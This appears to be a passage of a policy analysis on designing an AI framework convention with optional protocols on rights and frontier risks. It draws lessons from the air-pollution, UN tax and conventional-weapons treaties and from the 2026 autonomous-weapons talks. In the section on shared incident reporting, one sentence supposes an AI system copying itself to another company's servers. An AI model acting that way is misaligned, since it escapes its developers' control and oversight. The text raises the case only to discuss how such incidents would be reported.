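The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution dates from 1979 and covers Europe, North America and part of Central Asia. Novikova (2020), in *The UNECE Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, counts 51 parties and eight protocols. The convention itself asks parties only to endeavour to limit air pollution and gradually reduce it. The protocols contain the specific duties:

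| Protocol | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (1984) | Help to pay for a shared programme that tracks pollution across borders |
| Sulphur (1985) | Cut emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993 |
| Nitrogen oxides (1988) | Keep emissions at or below their 1987 level from the end of 1994 |
| Volatile organic compounds (1991) | For most parties, cut emissions by 30% by 1999 |
| Sulphur (1994) | Stay below a national ceiling, based partly on how much acid the affected land and water can absorb |
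| Heavy metals (1998) | Reduce emissions of lead, cadmium and mercury |
| Persistent organic pollutants (1998) | End the production and use of certain long-lasting poisons, and restrict others |
| Acid rain, excess nutrients and ozone near the ground (1999) | Stay below national ceilings for four pollutants |

These duties differ greatly in form. A government that joined all eight protocols would pay a bill, meet emission limits and ban certain pesticides. The duties also affect different industries. Sulphur limits mainly affect power stations, nitrogen oxide limits affect car makers, and the 1999 protocol affects farmers because one of the four pollutants it covers is ammonia, which manure gives off.

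Membership also varies. Nearly all the convention's parties have joined the monitoring protocol, but only about half joined the 1985 protocol on sulphur. Novikova reports that even the European Union had joined only seven of the eight protocols. Some governments took many years to ratify a protocol they had signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* shows that Austria and Canada signed the 1999 protocol that December and Belgium signed it in February 2000. Belgium ratified it in 2007, Canada in 2017 and Austria in 2024. Armenia also signed in December 1999 and has no ratification listed, although the database shows that it joined the monitoring protocol in 2014.

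Much of the convention's value comes from its monitoring programme. Stations across the region measure pollutants, and scientists calculate how much of one country's pollution falls on another. This work is useful for sulphur, nitrogen oxides and mercury, so a new protocol can start with data and methods that governments already know.

AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors who monitor large computing facilities might notice that a company is training a very powerful system. But they would learn little about whether a police force is tracking everyone who attends a protest, because the software for that may run on a few ordinary servers. Regulators would have to look for the two violations in different places.

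### The UN tax convention

States are now writing a UN framework convention on tax and two protocols at the same time. According to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026), the first protocol deals with taxes on services that companies sell across borders, including digital services, and the second with ways to avoid or settle tax disputes. On 4 December 2026 the negotiating committee was halfway through its sixth session, in Nairobi. It plans three more sessions in 2027 and is due to send the final texts to the UN General Assembly in September of that year.

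In July 2026 the diplomats leading the work published a separate negotiating draft for each of the three texts, and the August session was the first to discuss the protocols from drafts (Eurodad, *UN Tax Convention negotiations*, 2026). A revised draft of the convention followed on 16 November (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). A new draft of the disputes protocol would let tax authorities take unresolved cases to binding arbitration (White, *UN Draft Proposes Binding Arbitration For Tax Disputes*, 2026). The United States, home to most of the big technology companies that the services protocol would affect, left the talks in February 2025 (Eurodad, *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*).

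The tax case is a weak test of how different one convention's protocols can be, because both of its protocols concern cross-border business, and finance ministries and tax lawyers can handle both. A dispute over how to describe the link between the convention and its protocols is more useful for AI.

The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (January 2026) repeated three of Article 37's four rules almost word for word, including the rule that protocols may supplement the convention, but left out the rule on interpretation. By July the drafters had changed the opening rule to let the parties adopt protocols "to implement or elaborate this Convention".

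Delegates disagreed about the new wording at the August session, according to the *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) by Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that supports the convention. Several governments, including those of Singapore, France and Germany, wanted the text to state more clearly that protocols were optional. Some delegates thought the new wording could make protocols look necessary for carrying out the convention. The United Kingdom asked whether protocols were supposed to put existing duties into practice or create new ones. Brazil, India and the African Group replied that the draft already made protocols optional. Hardly anyone seems to have wanted compulsory protocols, so the argument was about wording, though the British question was also about what protocols should do.

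If protocols to an AI convention may only implement or elaborate it, each one has to develop a duty that the convention already contains. A convention that contains only human-rights duties could then hardly have a protocol on frontier risks. "Supplement" is the safer word for a convention whose protocols cover very different subjects, because it lets drafters add a subject that the convention barely mentions.

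Governments may also use protocols to seek what they could not get into the convention. In Nairobi, Pakistan complained that the revised draft gave countries no right to tax and left out the fair taxation of multinational companies. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025, updated since) reports that Pakistan called for an additional protocol on taxing the digital and globalised economy.

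### What the AI protocols would share

A rights protocol and a frontier-risk protocol would share more than the word "AI", but each of the likely common elements has limits.

Both protocols would need to define an AI system, but they would use the definition differently. A city that rates its residents with a simple points formula and a team of clerks would do much the same harm as one that uses machine learning, so the drafters of a rights protocol might want to cover schemes that barely count as AI. A frontier-risk protocol would cover only a small number of the most capable systems. One definition could include both kinds of system, but it would settle few of the difficult cases in either protocol.

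General scientific advice would be easier to share. The same researchers can explain how quickly AI is improving, how reliable it is and what it costs to run. This would help one committee judge whether governments can now search millions of video recordings cheaply, and another judge when systems might become hard to control. Their advice would be less useful on particular cases, which need different specialists.

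Incident reports could use a common form and database, but they would come from different people. When an AI system copies itself to another company's servers, the developer will often be the first to know, and may want to report it confidentially so that nobody learns how to repeat it. A government that spies on its critics is unlikely to report itself, so reports would have to come from the people affected, journalists or former officials, some of whom would need protection from that government.

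The two protocols would probably overlap most in their duties on companies. The same general-purpose model may be able to help a security service read private messages and help someone else attack a power grid. Its developer could keep records, test the model and check important customers for both protocols. Firms that rent out computing power could do some of the same checks. These shared duties would cover some of the most important companies, but far from everyone the two protocols would regulate, because many surveillance companies build cameras or specialised software, not frontier models, and many social-scoring schemes would belong to governments.

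### Is the common part too thin?

A critic could fairly say that if each protocol needs its own detailed definitions, experts and reporting channels, the two are in effect separate treaties. The convention would give them only a secretariat and a meeting, and governments would spend years negotiating it before they banned anything.

The tax talks give this objection some support. Hongler and Mosquera (2026), in comments on the July draft, argue that states should regard the tax convention as "the lowest common denominator" and should not be able to make reservations to it. That rule is reasonable where countries already share a subject. But the less two protocols have in common, the lower the common denominator is likely to be. *International Law at the UN Tax Convention*, by the human-rights organisation GI-ESCR, describes a trade-off between vague duties, which make a convention easier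 to ratify, and substantive ones, which may attract fewer states.

Optional parts can further reduce what a convention requires of every party. In August, some governments wanted to choose which elements of the UN tax convention's protocol on services would apply to them (Pinner, 2026, *Nations Want Optionality In UN Tax Pact's Services Protocol*). According to the Tax Justice Network, Tanzania warned that if protocols, their provisions and the convention's own articles all became optional, tax cooperation would be optional too. An AI convention with two optional bans would need at least a few duties that every party had to accept.

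Guns and human trafficking have almost nothing in common, but the protocols on them share a substantial convention on organised crime because prosecutors need the same help from abroad in both kinds of case. This suggests that the drafters of an AI convention should look for procedures that both protocols would use, and worry less about whether the two bans resemble each other.

The two protocols could share a procedure for help between regulators, even if they were adopted for different reasons and relied on different experts. Suppose a city buys a scoring system from a foreign company, and the national regulator suspects that the system breaks the rights protocol. The regulator needs the design documents, which are abroad. An AI convention could require the company's home government to obtain them. Another regulator could use the same procedure to request the records of a foreign developer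 it suspected of training a prohibited system. The convention could also let governments ask each other to preserve evidence or to order a company to suspend a service.

This reply only partly succeeds. Villalobos and Maas warn that many proposals for AI institutions rest on superficial analogies, which can lead states to copy unsuitable models. An important weakness of the comparison with organised crime is that nearly every government, at least officially, wants traffickers and illegal arms dealers caught, whereas many of the AI bans would restrict governments themselves. A state that runs a mass-surveillance programme will not help a foreign regulator investigate it, and a state that regards its leading AI company as a strategic asset may be nearly as unhelpful.

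The organised-crime treaties mostly avoid this problem. The firearms protocol does not apply to arms transactions between states, and the convention lets a government refuse legal assistance that it considers likely to harm its security. If an AI convention copied those exceptions, it could still help regulators deal with private companies, including those that sell scoring systems abroad, but it would do far less about state surveillance or military AI programmes.

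## Ratifying protocols one at a time

A government that runs a mass-surveillance programme is unlikely to join a rights protocol, but it might still accept a ban on AI systems that nobody can control. Separate ratification would let it accept the ban without joining the rights protocol. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has given states this kind of choice since 1983, and several major military powers have used it to decline protocols they did not want.

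### The rules of the weapons convention

The convention's bans are all in its protocols, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state can choose which protocols to accept, but it must accept at least two when it joins the convention. It can add others at any time. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, offers two model forms, one for states joining the convention and one for existing parties accepting more protocols.

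Article 5 gives each protocol its own start date. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, whatever happens to the other protocols. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the official list for the protocol on blinding lasers, shows that Hungary became the twentieth state to accept it on 30 January 1998 and that it entered into force on 30 July. If Hungary had waited, the laser ban would have bound nobody, but the rules on mines and incendiary weapons would have applied as before.

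Article 7 deals with wars in which only some of the countries have accepted a protocol. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every country in the war had joined it, so a single outsider released all the others from its rules. Under Article 7, countries that have accepted the same protocol must still follow it towards one another when an outsider is in the war. They must also follow it towards the outsider if that country accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records.

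### Which protocols states have accepted

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* gives these totals for 18 March 2025:

| Treaty | Subject | In force since | Parties | Share of the convention's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | General rules | 1983 | 128 | 100% |
| Protocol I | Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect | 1983 | 121 | 95% |
| Protocol II, original | Mines and booby traps | 1983 | 96 | 75% |
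| Protocol II, as amended in 1996 | Stricter rules on mines and booby traps | 1998 | 107 | 84% |
| Protocol III | Incendiary weapons | 1983 | 117 | 91% |
| Protocol IV | Blinding lasers | 1998 | 111 | 87% |
| Protocol V | Explosive remnants of war | 2006 | 99 | 77% |

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* still listed 128 states as parties in May 2026. By a count of the official lists for each protocol, about 85 of them, or two-thirds, have accepted rules on all five subjects.

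They include China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. UNODA's state-by-state table of June 2024 shows what some other countries with large armed forces have left out:

| State | Subjects on which it has accepted no protocol |
|---|---|
| Israel | Incendiary weapons; explosive remnants of war |
| Türkiye | Incendiary weapons; explosive remnants of war |
| South Korea | Incendiary weapons; blinding lasers |
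| Japan | Explosive remnants of war |
| Saudi Arabia | Mines and booby traps |

Egypt, Iran and North Korea have not joined the convention at all, although Egypt signed it in 1981.

### Four states and two AI protocols

Suppose four states, Arvania, Belmora, Cordia and Dunland, ratify a framework convention on AI. The convention requires its parties to report serious AI incidents to one another and to share the cost of a secretariat. Its rights protocol bans social scoring and mass surveillance. Its frontier-risk protocol bans training AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, and lets inspectors visit large computing facilities. Enough other states have joined each protocol to bring it into force.

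Arvania ratifies both protocols, Belmora only the rights protocol, Cordia only the frontier-risk protocol, and Dunland neither. Each pair of states then has these treaties in common:

| | Belmora | Cordia | Dunland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arvania** | Convention and rights protocol | Convention and frontier-risk protocol | Convention |
| **Belmora** | | Convention | Convention |
| **Cordia** | | | Convention |

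All four states owe one another incident reports and a share of the budget. Arvania and Belmora are also bound to each other by the ban on social scoring. If an Arvanian city starts rating its residents, Belmora can complain under the rights protocol, but Cordia and Dunland cannot. Arvania and Cordia are bound to each other by the ban on dangerous systems and must admit the inspectors. Belmora and Cordia have accepted different bans, so neither owes the other anything beyond the convention. Neither ban applies between Dunland and any other state.

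A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, but it can also benefit people in other states. If Belmora ends a social-scoring scheme, everyone who lives there benefits, including immigrants from Cordia. If Arvania and Cordia stop training dangerous systems, Belmora and Dunland become safer without giving anything up. But if a company in Belmora is close to building such a system, inspectors cannot visit it, and Arvania and Cordia have no treaty right to demand that it stop. They still face much of the danger even though they have restrained their own companies.

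A clause like Article 7 of the weapons convention would not help them. Duties in war can apply between some pairs of states and not others, because an army can refrain from using lasers against one enemy and still use them against another. But if Arvania trains a dangerous AI system, it exposes every other state to the risk, whichever treaties they have joined. The duty not to train such a system is therefore interdependent. Before accepting that duty, Arvania would want to know whether Belmora was going to join. The drafters could make Belmora's participation part of the protocol's entry-into-force threshold.

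Separate ratification could also limit help between regulators. The organised-crime convention's procedures cover a protocol's crimes only between parties to that protocol. If an AI convention copied this rule, a Belmoran regulator could not use the AI convention to get the design documents of a scoring system built in Cordia. The drafters could instead require every party to the convention to help with investigations under either protocol, but Cordia might object that this would make it enforce a ban it had refused to accept.

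### Adding a minimum

Under the weapons convention's rules, Dunland could not have joined, because it has accepted no protocol. An AI convention could set a minimum too, with these effects:

| State | If parties must accept at least one protocol | If parties must accept any two |
|---|---|---|
| Arvania | No change | No change |
| Belmora | No change | Add the frontier-risk protocol or stay out |
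| Cordia | No change | Add the rights protocol or stay out |
| Dunland | Choose a protocol or stay out | Accept both or stay out |

Requiring states to ratify at least one protocol affects only Dunland, which would probably choose the less burdensome one. If Dunland has no advanced AI developers, that is likely to be the frontier-risk protocol. Dunland might instead stay out of the convention, and the other states would then lose its incident reports and its share of the budget.

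If the convention required states to accept at least two protocols, they would have to accept both, since only two exist. Belmora and Cordia would each have to accept the ban they had refused or leave the convention.

The weapons convention has never had this problem because it started with three protocols. A state can accept or reject each protocol, so *n* protocols allow 2ⁿ combinations. A state must accept at least two, which rules out accepting none and the *n* ways of accepting only one, leaving 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations. With two protocols, the only permitted combination would be both. With three, states had four, and with five, counting both versions of the mines protocol as one, they have 26.

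The minimum has therefore become easier to meet as the convention has grown, but it no longer guarantees that any two parties have a protocol in common. When there were only three protocols, two states that each accepted at least two of them had to share at least one. With more protocols, they may share none. Monaco and Burundi, for example, both meet the minimum but have no protocol in common. UNODA's table shows that Monaco accepted the protocol on undetectable fragments and the amended protocol on mines, while Burundi accepted the original protocol on mines and the one on explosive remnants.

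An AI convention could restore the overlap by adding a third protocol, perhaps on help between regulators, and requiring each state to accept any two of the three. Belmora could then accept the new protocol and the one on rights, and Cordia could accept the new protocol and the one on frontier risk. The two states could request documents from each other, and Dunland could not join without accepting at least one ban. This would work only while there were three protocols. Drafters who expect more protocols would do better to name the ones that count towards the minimum.

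### What states gain from choosing

The main argument for letting states choose among protocols is that more will join if they can refuse the parts they cannot accept. The United States, for example, joined the weapons convention in March 1995 with the protocols on undetectable fragments and mines, but did not accept the one on incendiary weapons until January 2009. If that protocol had been compulsory, the United States might have stayed out of the convention until then. Israel, South Korea and Türkiye still reject the incendiary weapons protocol, but all three have accepted the amended rules on mines.

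Nobody can know what these states would have done without a choice, and some might have accepted every protocol to avoid being left out. Even with the choice, 67 UN members remain outside the convention. The organised-crime convention does not require members to accept any of its protocols, and nearly every state has joined it. This slightly favours letting states join without accepting a protocol, but the comparison is weak evidence because almost every government wants help catching criminals, while many are reluctant to restrict their own weapons.

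Separate protocols also allow progress on one subject while another is stuck. The conference that adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995 did not adopt the amended rules on mines until May 1996. If the two had been a single package, the laser ban would have had to wait. Governments are now taking the same approach to autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the convention's parties agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, which might become a binding protocol. States could accept or reject such a protocol without reopening the other five.

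Ratifying protocols separately could be a considerable advantage for AI. States could ban social scoring while still disputing how to inspect data centres, or ban systems that could cause a catastrophe while still disputing the use of police cameras. The more urgent protocol would benefit most, provided its supporters did not need to offer concessions on the other to get it agreed. Negotiators sometimes reach agreement because each side can give way on a different subject.

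States can also join more protocols later, and many have. France joined the weapons convention in 1988 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until 2002. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre* shows that the United Kingdom joined the protocol on explosive remnants in May 2024, more than twenty years after states adopted it. Benin joined the convention in 1989 and added three protocols on the same day in 2019. Such delays would harm a frontier-risk protocol much more than a rights protocol, especially if a country with a leading AI developer joined late.

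### Taking the cheap protocol

One objection is that states will accept only the protocol that restricts them least and claim credit for supporting the whole convention. A government can truthfully call itself a party to the weapons convention whether it has accepted two protocols or all of them.

The totals give this objection only limited support. The protocol on undetectable fragments has the most parties, and it requires little of armies that have no such weapons. But the protocol on incendiary weapons, which can force air forces to change how they fight, comes second. It is ahead of the protocol on blinding lasers, which states banned before armies had put them into general use. The age of the protocols explains the totals at least as well as how strict they are. The fragments and incendiary protocols date from 1980 and have 121 and 117 parties. The laser protocol of 1995 has 111, the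 amended mines protocol of 1996 has 107, and the explosive-remnants protocol of 2003 has 99. Older protocols have more parties, except for the original mines protocol, which many newer parties have skipped in favour of the amended version.

Very few states have stopped at the minimum of two protocols. Monaco, Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire did, and none of them is a major military power. This suggests that most governments want more than the credit for joining, although accepting another protocol may simply be easy for a state that does not own the weapon it covers.

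Which states have not joined a protocol matters more than how many have. Monaco counts as much as the United States in a list of parties, but the protocol on incendiary weapons matters most for countries with large air forces, and Israel, South Korea and Türkiye have all stayed out of it. A list also doesn't show why a state joined, whether it had anything to give up, or whether it has kept its promises since.

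The objection is more serious for AI because a protocol that is easy for one state to accept may be hard for another. A state without advanced AI developers can accept the frontier-risk protocol while changing little, even if it watches its own population closely. A democracy with strict privacy laws and a leading AI company might find the rights protocol easy and the frontier-risk protocol very hard. If each state ratified only the protocols it found easy, the parties to each protocol would mainly be the states that had least to change.

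This would damage the two protocols differently. A rights protocol among well-behaved governments would still be useful, because it would make it harder for their successors to introduce social scoring. A frontier-risk protocol among states with no frontier developers would prevent almost nothing, even if a hundred of them joined, and the large number of parties would give a false impression of safety.

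### Uneven ratifications and reservations

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who has written on autonomous weapons, has argued that uneven ratifications and reservations weaken this kind of regime. Ratification of the weapons convention is uneven. Mexico and South Korea are both parties, but the only protocol they share is the one on undetectable fragments. Mexico accepted the original protocol on mines, while South Korea accepted only the amended one. The parties also agreed in 2001 to extend the convention to civil wars, but by March 2025 only 90 of the 128 had accepted that change.

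Military lawyers can cope with some of this by looking up which rules apply between two countries. A company that sells AI systems in forty countries would find it harder, particularly if each country had also used reservations to add its own exceptions. The weapons convention has no article that forbids or limits reservations.

The protocol on incendiary weapons, for example, bans all air attacks with such weapons on military targets located among civilians. When the United States accepted the protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to make these attacks if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less damage than attacks with other weapons. According to Denmark, the United States had given the example of a biological-weapons plant, where great heat might be needed to destroy the toxins.

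At least ten EU governments objected to the reservation in the first week of February 2010. Germany complained that it would let a military commander decide whether the rules applied. Belgium thought the reservation could deprive the protocol of any useful effect. Finland considered the reservation to have no legal effect between itself and the United States. Yet most of the objecting governments added that the protocol would still be in force between them and the United States. The United States therefore counts as one of the protocol's 117 parties, although its allies dispute what it has agreed to.

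A similar reservation could exempt a government from most of an AI ban. One government might join the rights protocol but reserve the right to monitor a whole city whenever it judged that this would do less harm than other kinds of policing. Another might accept the ban on dangerous AI systems except for those its defence ministry considered necessary. Each would be listed as a party but could still do much of what the protocol was meant to stop.

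### Comparing the remedies

A minimum-acceptance rule is the easiest remedy to write, but it does little against selective ratification when there are only two protocols. Requiring one protocol only excludes states like Dunland, and requiring both makes them mandatory. Excluding Dunland also has a drawback, because a state that has joined only the convention still reports incidents and attends the meetings, where other governments can press it to do more. A reasonable compromise might be to let states join with no protocol but require them to accept one within, say, five years.

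A compulsory core of duties would do more. The weapons convention imposes few duties on every party, so a state's obligations depend mostly on which protocols it has accepted. An AI convention could require all its parties to report incidents and help foreign regulators. A state that accepted only the less demanding protocol would then still do something useful for the others. The core could not include either ban, though, without driving away the states that wanted only the other one.

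Neither remedy deals with reservations. Austria cited the general rule against reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose, but no court or committee had the job of deciding who was right, so each government reached its own conclusion. A sentence in each AI protocol forbidding reservations to its central ban would settle the matter in advance.

Such a rule might keep some states out of a protocol, as it might have kept the United States out of the one on incendiary weapons. That loss matters less when states ratify protocols separately, because a state that cannot accept one ban in full can still belong to the convention and the other protocol. If a single treaty contained both bans, the same rule could keep the state out of everything. Optional protocols should therefore probably have stricter rules on reservations than large package treaties do.

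Governments would still look for ways around the rule. When France accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons, it made an "interpretative declaration" that dropping these weapons from aircraft should not be presumed less accurate than other methods. Such a declaration is supposed to explain how a state understands a rule, but it can come close to changing the rule. The AI protocols could provide that a declaration has no effect if it narrows the ban, and name a body to decide disputed cases.

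Some states may need more time to comply rather than an exception, and the amended mines protocol provides for this. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* records that Belarus used a clause in the protocol's technical annex to postpone one requirement for nine years. China also postponed several requirements, while Hungary said it would not use the delay. A rights protocol could give a poor country a fixed period of two or three years to replace a banned surveillance system. A frontier-risk protocol could allow extra time to set up inspections but not to comply with the ban itself, since a state could use even a short delay to finish training the system that the others had agreed not to build.

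## Who decides on new protocols and on changes to them

Governments have to adopt a protocol before any state can choose to join it, and its parties may later want to change it. Adopting a protocol and revising one are separate powers, and a treaty can give them to different groups of states or set different voting rules for each.

The weapons convention gives decisions on new protocols and decisions on amendments to different groups. Under Article 8, every state at the conference may take part in adopting a new protocol, but only the parties to an existing protocol may adopt amendments to it. Israel has never joined the protocol on incendiary weapons, so it could not stop the parties from making that protocol stricter. It could, however, block a new protocol on another weapon, because the convention's parties decide on new protocols by consensus.

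### A veto over protocols that a state need not join

A decision by consensus passes without a vote if no government formally objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement among the 128 parties, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

A government may want to block an optional protocol even though it can decline to join, because the protocol can still affect it. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that involve the banned weapon, and its arms companies may lose customers. Critics at home can point to an agreed standard. If enough states follow the rule for long enough, it may also become customary law, which can bind a state that has not ratified the protocol.

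There is still a serious argument for consensus. China, India, Russia and the United States have accepted rules on all five of the convention's subjects, probably in part because each could have blocked a text it found intolerable. A majority could adopt stricter protocols, but these four countries could refuse to join them.

### Where consensus worked, and where states left

The most admired protocol adopted this way is Protocol IV, which the parties agreed to in Vienna in October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, while the United States and other countries resisted. The Pentagon removed a major obstacle in September 1995 when it announced that it would not use such weapons.

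The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as evidence that states can act before a weapon is in widespread use. It is good evidence of that, but armies gave up little. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinds a soldier by accident. A ban on training the most capable AI systems would take away something the leading countries value much more.

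Consensus produced a weaker result on land mines. The rules that the parties adopted in May 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to write a separate treaty and sign it by the end of 1997. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and refused to sign when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

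The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. In November 2006 the convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started talks outside the convention. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. China, Russia and the United States have not joined either of the two separate treaties.

Meanwhile, the weapons convention's parties kept working on their own cluster-munitions protocol. The November 2011 draft would have banned munitions made before 1980 but let armies keep many newer ones. The United States wanted it, but this time the other side used the veto. About fifty states, many of which had joined the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft even though none of them would have had to join the protocol. They thought a weaker second agreement would make a banned weapon acceptable again.

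Supporters of regulation, as well as opponents, can therefore have a reason to block an optional protocol. Governments that had already agreed on a strict ban on mass surveillance might well veto a later protocol that allowed it with a judge's permission.

### An expert report on autonomous weapons

The convention's parties are now discussing a weapon that depends on AI, and these talks are the closest current equivalent to a test of an AI protocol. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The experts were to prepare material for an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

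The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting a week later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic and unofficial transcript of that meeting. The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgement, and measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

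*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026, in Japanese) gives more of the content. The description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in, but excludes cases where the person planning an attack chooses the specific target and the time. Among other measures, states should limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. Responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine.

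Agreement on a description was progress, and the American delegate said that the group had long been unable to reach it. But the group gave up some restrictions to reach consensus. The July draft contained four paragraphs of prohibitions, which ICRC (2026) had particularly highlighted before the last session. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained in September that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that every earlier version had required the weapons to be reliable and predictable, and their use to be traceable, and that the final text had dropped all three requirements. The ICRC's delegate regretted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had been removed despite broad support.

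Those losses matter for a frontier-risk protocol because unpredictable behaviour is one of its main concerns. Governments could agree that people should control these weapons, but found it much harder to agree that a weapon is unlawful if nobody can predict its behaviour.

### What governments wanted next

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States was less blunt at that meeting and asked for more time, smaller technical groups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document because governments could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, could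 make war safer for civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a protocol within a year. The campaign groups Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) also called for a one-year mandate, and a Human Rights Watch official accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, sought a compromise, with a draft protocol due in 2028.

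Other governments' positions were harder to classify. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against parallel sets of rules. Singapore liked the idea of binding rules but doubted that they would be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a call for the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but it could only urge the parties to act.

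The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. The proposals before them and the eventual decision compare as follows:

| Source | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer, as committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
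| Decision of the conference | An instrument whose legal form is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted almost a hundred supporters of binding rules. If nearly all of them were parties to the convention, they had more than the 86 of 128 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but the conference did not vote.

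Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank. His account is the most detailed one, but it is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. On Thursday, the main words of Schialer's proposal were put in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Nobody seemed to know what that was, or how it would fit under a convention that is already a framework. The supporters then gave up the word "protocol". They first accepted an instrument presumed to become a protocol, and later one with binding and non-binding elements.

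At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three the reference was gone, and the experts were now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" but did not name them.

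According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the experts to specify how the existing laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws, and to consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on 1 March, and for ten more in 2028. Their report must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

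The document does not specify what that recommendation should be. Switzerland's foreign ministry nevertheless called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The experts will now write an instrument, where before they could only collect elements for one. But they have to agree on the recommendation by consensus, and the parties would then have to adopt any protocol by consensus. Russia and the United States will therefore have at least two more chances to block a protocol, even though neither would have to join it.

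### The Article 8 route

The convention offers another way to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) sets it out as an option for when consensus fails:

1. One or more parties send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General.
2. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference.
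4. All states can attend, including those outside the convention.

Panama raised this option at the preparatory meeting. Almost a hundred governments favour binding rules, so the option's supporters might well find 65 that would agree to a conference.

But the majority rule covers only the calling of the conference. Under Article 8, any new protocol must be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that it could therefore still veto the protocol's adoption. Supporters could reply that "manner" refers to adoption at an international conference. Under the general law of treaties, such a conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. That reply seems reasonable, but the text does not settle the matter, and the dispute could take up much of the conference.

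If the supporters won, they would have a protocol that its strongest opponents had resisted throughout. They could have achieved much the same result through a separate treaty, as they did with mines. The advantage of Article 8 is that the new rules would belong to an established convention with its own secretariat and meetings. A drawback is that the opponents would take part in the negotiations, whereas Canada could choose whom to invite to the mine treaty talks.

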